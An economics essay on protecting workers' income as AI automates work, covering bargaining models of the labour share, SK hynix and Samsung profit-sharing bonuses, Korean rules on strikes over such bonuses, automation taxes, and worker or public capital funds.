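If AI does most of the work, agreements about wages and jobs can protect only a small part of income. A fixed share of profits or a tax on the gains could protect more, and people who own capital could still earn income from it even if nobody needed their work. South Korean chip workers have already won a fixed share of the profits from the AI boom. But the money goes to a small group, and the government now says unions may not be able to strike for such deals.

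### When AI does almost all the work

In the efficient bargaining model, the labour share is s = β + (1 − β)ε, where β is the fraction of the rent that workers win and ε is the elasticity of output with respect to labour. If AI takes over almost every task, ε approaches zero and the labour share approaches β. With β at 0.2, workers would still receive about a fifth of value added, even though they would do almost none of the tasks.

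That is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the firm produces nothing if talks fail. A firm that AI can run would keep producing during a strike, so workers could bargain only over what it would lose without them. If F is normal value added and F₀ is what the firm could produce during a strike, the labour share becomes

s = ε + β(1 − ε − F₀/F)

Suppose ε has fallen to 0.1 and β is still 0.2. If a strike stops all production, workers receive 28% of value added. If AI can keep 80% of production going, they receive 12%. Once AI can produce everything without them, they receive nothing, however well they negotiate.

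Labour's claim would then have to rest on something other than the threat of a strike. A law could reserve certain work for people. Workers could also sign a contract while employers still need them, as musicians did when they won a fee on every record. But they would have to renew most contracts from a weaker position.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen without bargaining. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any work with enough compute (the computing power of chips and data centres), and that compute grows without limit. AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as energy production and logistics. People may keep some of the rest, such as hospitality and the arts.

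Wages don't fall to zero in this model, because compute that replaces a person can't do anything else at the same time. A worker can earn up to the value of the compute needed to do the same job. But compute keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't, so the labour share tends to zero. It can't exceed

H / (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute and H is the compute needed to replicate everyone's work. Restrepo puts current capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing each of 8 billion people took 10¹⁶, H would be about 80,000 times today's capacity, and compute would have to double about 16 times before the ceiling fell to 50%. It could fall much sooner, because many jobs may need far less computing than a brain performs.

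Restrepo also shows that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to work outside the zone. The argument fails if workers in the zone have to compete with AI for scarce land or energy, although Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both. It also applies only to total wages, so people who lose the last task that only they could do may still take a large pay cut.

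### A share of profits at SK hynix

SK hynix, which makes memory chips for AI data centres, agreed with its unions in 2025 to put 10% of operating profit into bonuses for ten years. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* that the company expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won in 2026. That would create a bonus pool of 25 trillion won (about $18 billion) for some 35,000 employees, or roughly 700 million won each.

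The labour share can fall even when bonuses are this large. Suppose a firm has value added of 100, pays wages of 60 and adds a tenth of the remaining 40 as a bonus. Its workers receive 64% of value added. If a boom doubles value added and wages stay the same, the bonus rises from 4 to 14, but the labour share falls to 37%. To keep it at 64%, the firm would have to pay out almost half of its profit as bonuses.

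A profit share does set a floor. However much value added grows, this firm's labour share cannot fall below β, here 10%, as long as the contract lasts and the firm keeps its staff.

SK hynix's promise to pay bonuses in cash lasted a year. In 2026 management proposed paying 60% of the bonuses in company shares, which the production workers' unions narrowly rejected. They then accepted half in shares and half in cash, with 57% in favour, according to *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026). The company may also defer up to 3% of wages in a loss-making year. Some employees founded a new union in protest, and shareholders sued the chief executive for agreeing to profit-linked bonuses without their approval.

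### The dispute at Samsung

Samsung's dispute began in late 2025, after SK hynix had agreed to share its profits. The unions asked for 15% of operating profit with no cap. Management offered 10% with a cap, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*. The two sides settled in May 2026, an hour before an 18-day strike was due to begin. Samsung will put 10.5% of an agreed measure of the chip division's performance into bonuses, with no cap.

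Samsung owes the bonuses only if its chip division earns more than 200 trillion won a year until 2028, and more than 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035, the Miami Herald reported. If the agreed measure equals operating profit, earnings of 201 trillion won would produce about 21 trillion in bonuses, while earnings of 199 trillion would produce none. Samsung pays the bonuses entirely in shares, and employees can sell only a third of them immediately, according to Digital Today.

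The deal divided the workforce. More than 60% of employees qualified for bonuses of about $370,000, according to *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026). Workers who make phones and appliances received shares worth 6 million won, about a hundredth as much. *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026) reports that one of their unions has demanded the equivalent of 1,000 shares for each employee, but that Samsung defends the gap by pointing to the divisions' results. In the second quarter of 2026, the chip division earned 89.2 trillion of the company's 89.5 trillion won in operating profit.

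On 3 December, the National Samsung Electronics Union voted to reject the chip bonus and demand new talks. Samsung refused four days later (Park, 2026, *Samsung Electronics rejects union's demand to renegotiate bonuses*, in Korean). The union's negotiators had signed the agreement, but the union argues that it had authorised negotiations only over 2026 pay, not a ten-year scheme. It plans to ask a court to stop the payments, which are due early in 2027. A court has already rejected a similar request from another union.

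Nobody in this dispute represents the people AI is most likely to replace. The bonuses go to workers who make chips for AI, while a translator who loses work to it has no claim on Samsung's profits. Profit-sharing at the translator's own employer would help only if that employer retained the gains from AI and continued to employ the translator.

### Can other unions copy these deals?

Other Korean unions, including those of carmakers and shipbuilders, have made similar demands, and Micron's union in Taiwan wants 15% of the company's global operating profit. But in September 2026, South Korea's labour ministry issued guidelines that let employers refuse to negotiate over bonuses fixed as a percentage of profit. The ministry argues that shareholders and creditors also have claims on that money (Lim, 2026, *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves*).

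The guidelines treat a decision to introduce AI in the same way. A union can demand talks once AI leads to specific plans for job cuts (Park, 2026, *'N% bonuses' excluded from strikes, but unions and business both unhappy*, in Korean). The guidelines don't undo existing agreements or bind the courts, but the labour minister said Samsung's planned strike could have been illegal under them (Lim, 2026, *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance*).

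The government is also considering a law that would require shareholders to approve such bonuses. The industry minister argues that shareholders bear the risks and have had no part in the debate. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions replies that negotiating how to share the gains from work is one of a union's most basic roles, according to Nam's *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz* (2026). Samsung's shareholders may already have a veto, because the company needs their approval each year to pay staff in its own shares, according to the Korean newspaper Metro's *Fate of Samsung's 'N% bonus' to be decided at next year's shareholder meeting* (2026).

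Samsung's workers could have stopped a factory at the height of a boom, but if courts follow the guidelines, other unions will have to win a share of profits without being able to strike for it.

### A temporary tax on automation

Economists usually advise governments not to tax machines. A tax on robots or AI makes production more expensive, whereas an income tax can redistribute the gains after firms have produced as cheaply as possible. The argument for an automation tax is that the income tax system can't easily compensate some of the workers harmed by automation.

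Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) find in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that a government should tax robots while routine workers who can no longer change occupation are still in the labour force. It should stop once they retire, because younger people can choose other careers. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, study displaced workers who take a long time to find new jobs and can't borrow enough to live on meanwhile. Firms ignore this hardship and automate too fast, so slowing them down can be efficient even if the government doesn't care about inequality.

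The best tax rate may be low. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) puts it between 1% and 3.7% for robots, and shows that it may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises. If a person costs 100 to do a task and AI costs 70, a 3.7% tax raises the cost of AI to only about 73. The tax would keep the task with the person only if AI cost more than about 96. By comparison, the "Tilly tax" on a synthetic performer that costs 20 and replaces an actor who costs 100 would have been 500%.

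A government could also stop favouring machines in its tax code. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. They calculated that the best combination of rates would raise employment by about 4% and the labour share by about 0.8 of a percentage point. The US labour share has fallen by slightly more than that in the past year.

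AI is harder to tax than robots because it may be one feature of an office program, and the same subscription may replace one employee and help another. A tax on all business software would also discourage uses that create jobs.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, therefore prefer to tax the people who gain. In their model, engineers and others who can build AI earn more as it improves, while workers it can replace earn less. Output grows by enough to compensate everyone. If the aim is only to maintain displaced workers' consumption, the tax rate rises at first and later falls. For example, if displaced workers need 10 and the winners earn 100, the rate is 10%. It rises to about 15% when those amounts are 20 and 130, then falls to about 8% when they are 25 and 300. If the aim is for everyone to gain equally, the rate must keep rising.

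If a monopoly produces the AI, a tax on its profits raises too little at first to cover the cost of compensation, but eventually covers all of it. The model assumes that higher taxes don't make people work less, so it probably understates this cost.

None of these payments would raise the measured labour share, because government benefits aren't pay for work. A country could fully compensate displaced workers and still report a record low labour share.

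### Giving workers or citizens capital

As the labour share falls, people could maintain their income by owning a larger share of capital. To keep 60% of national income, workers would need the shares of all capital income shown in the table, which include what they already receive through pensions and savings.

| Labour share | Share of capital income that workers would need |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
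| 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 0% | 60% |

Employers can provide some of this capital, as Samsung and SK hynix do when they pay bonuses in shares. But an employee whose savings are mostly in one company could lose both job and savings if it fails. In 1976, Sweden's main union confederation backed a plan by its economist Rudolf Meidner to pool the risk. Each year, large companies would have issued new shares worth 20% of their profits to union-controlled funds. If a company's annual profits were 10% of its share value, the funds would have owned half the company after about 35 years. Employers fought the plan. Sweden adopted a much weaker version in 1983 and ended it in the early 1990s.

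Public ownership could benefit people who have no employer. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, point to Norway, which invests its oil profits in a national fund that probably benefits most citizens. But Norway's government had a new source of income to invest. A country without one would have to buy shares in AI companies, tax the companies or take shares from their owners. Taxing companies or taking shares could discourage investment.

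### Is the labour share the wrong target?

Autor and Kausik argue that a falling labour share can be good for workers. If automation cuts the share from 60% to 54%, hourly wages still rise as long as output per hour grows by more than 11%. They estimate that the labour share is above the level that maximises wages in all 12 rich countries they studied. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the share raises wages by 2.4%, and they estimate that the share's decline contributed about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

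These estimates are less reliable than they look, because they depend on the unit used to measure capital. In the simplest version of the model, with an elasticity of substitution of one, a 1% fall in the share changes wages by

λ ln k − 1 per cent

where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour worked. With a share of 60% and capital of $250 per hour, wages rise by 2.3%. If we write the same capital as 0.25 thousand dollars, wages fall by 1.8%. The calculation holds general productivity constant while the labour share changes, and what that means depends on the unit. This doesn't affect the basic point that wages can rise while the share falls, which other models also support.

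Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They expect wages to fall too if labour's share falls because firms use market power to raise prices. Market power may explain some of the recent fall in labour's share in America, since profits have risen much faster than labour costs.

Autor and Kausik accept that a lower labour share can harm workers in other ways. A few people own most capital, so inequality tends to grow when labour's share falls, even if the average wage rises. Concentrated wealth can also bring political power. They compare this danger to the situation in mineral-rich countries, where labour's share is typically low and monarchs or small elites often control the income from minerals. Norway avoided this, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

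The labour share is therefore a poor measure of living standards but a useful indicator of who has power. Restrepo points out that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in an AGI economy they would not be missed. People living on public payments could then defend that income by voting, but not by striking.

### Steering AI towards work for people

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that workers and governments should influence AI before such a loss of power occurs. In their view, companies put too much effort into replacing people and too little into tools that make human expertise more valuable or create new tasks. Workers know where such tools would help, so unions can press employers to choose them. For example, an AI system that lets nurses handle cases that used to need a doctor would increase demand for nurses, though it might reduce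 demand for doctors.

This approach has an advantage over profit-sharing and taxes. If people continue to do essential tasks, ε stays high and a strike still stops production, so workers keep both their wages and their bargaining power. It also fits Autor and Kausik's argument, because it aims to raise the value of people's work, whatever happens to labour's share of income.

Unions have limited influence over the technology, however. A hospital usually buys AI from a company that doesn't bargain with the hospital's nurses. The nurses may persuade the hospital to choose a different product, but they can't direct the supplier's research. Large groups of hospitals that negotiated jointly with unions could have more influence. Even so, new tasks protect workers only while people do them better or more cheaply than AI, and in Restrepo's model people eventually lose that advantage in all the work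 that growth depends on.

### Comparing the options

A levy is a charge an employer pays under a collective agreement each time it uses a machine or sells what the machine produces. Coal companies, for example, paid the miners' fund for every ton of coal. The table compares a levy with the other options.

| Option | Who benefits | Does it slow the adoption of AI? | Could it survive near-full automation? |
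|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-sharing agreement | Staff of profitable firms with strong unions | Very little at 10%, since owners keep 90% of any saving | Only until it expires, and only for people still employed |
| Levy on the use of AI | People the union's fund covers, who may include former workers | Yes, especially if the levy is close to a worker's pay | Yes, but workers might be unable to renew it |
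| Temporary automation tax | Workers at risk of displacement | Yes, deliberately | No, because it is meant to end |
| Tax on profits or high incomes | Anyone the government chooses to pay | Less than a tax on AI itself | Yes, while voters can defend it |
| Worker or public funds | Members or all citizens | Not directly, though taking shares from owners could discourage investment | Yes, while the law protects their ownership |
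| AI that complements workers | Workers with the relevant skills, including non-members | It slows some uses and encourages others | No |

The options that could last longest cover the most people, but they depend mainly on governments. Unions can act sooner by accepting AI in return for shares or a permanent fund while a strike would still be expensive for employers. The agreements at SK hynix and Samsung run until 2034 and 2035, and the unions will then have to renew them with employers that may need far fewer people to make chips.
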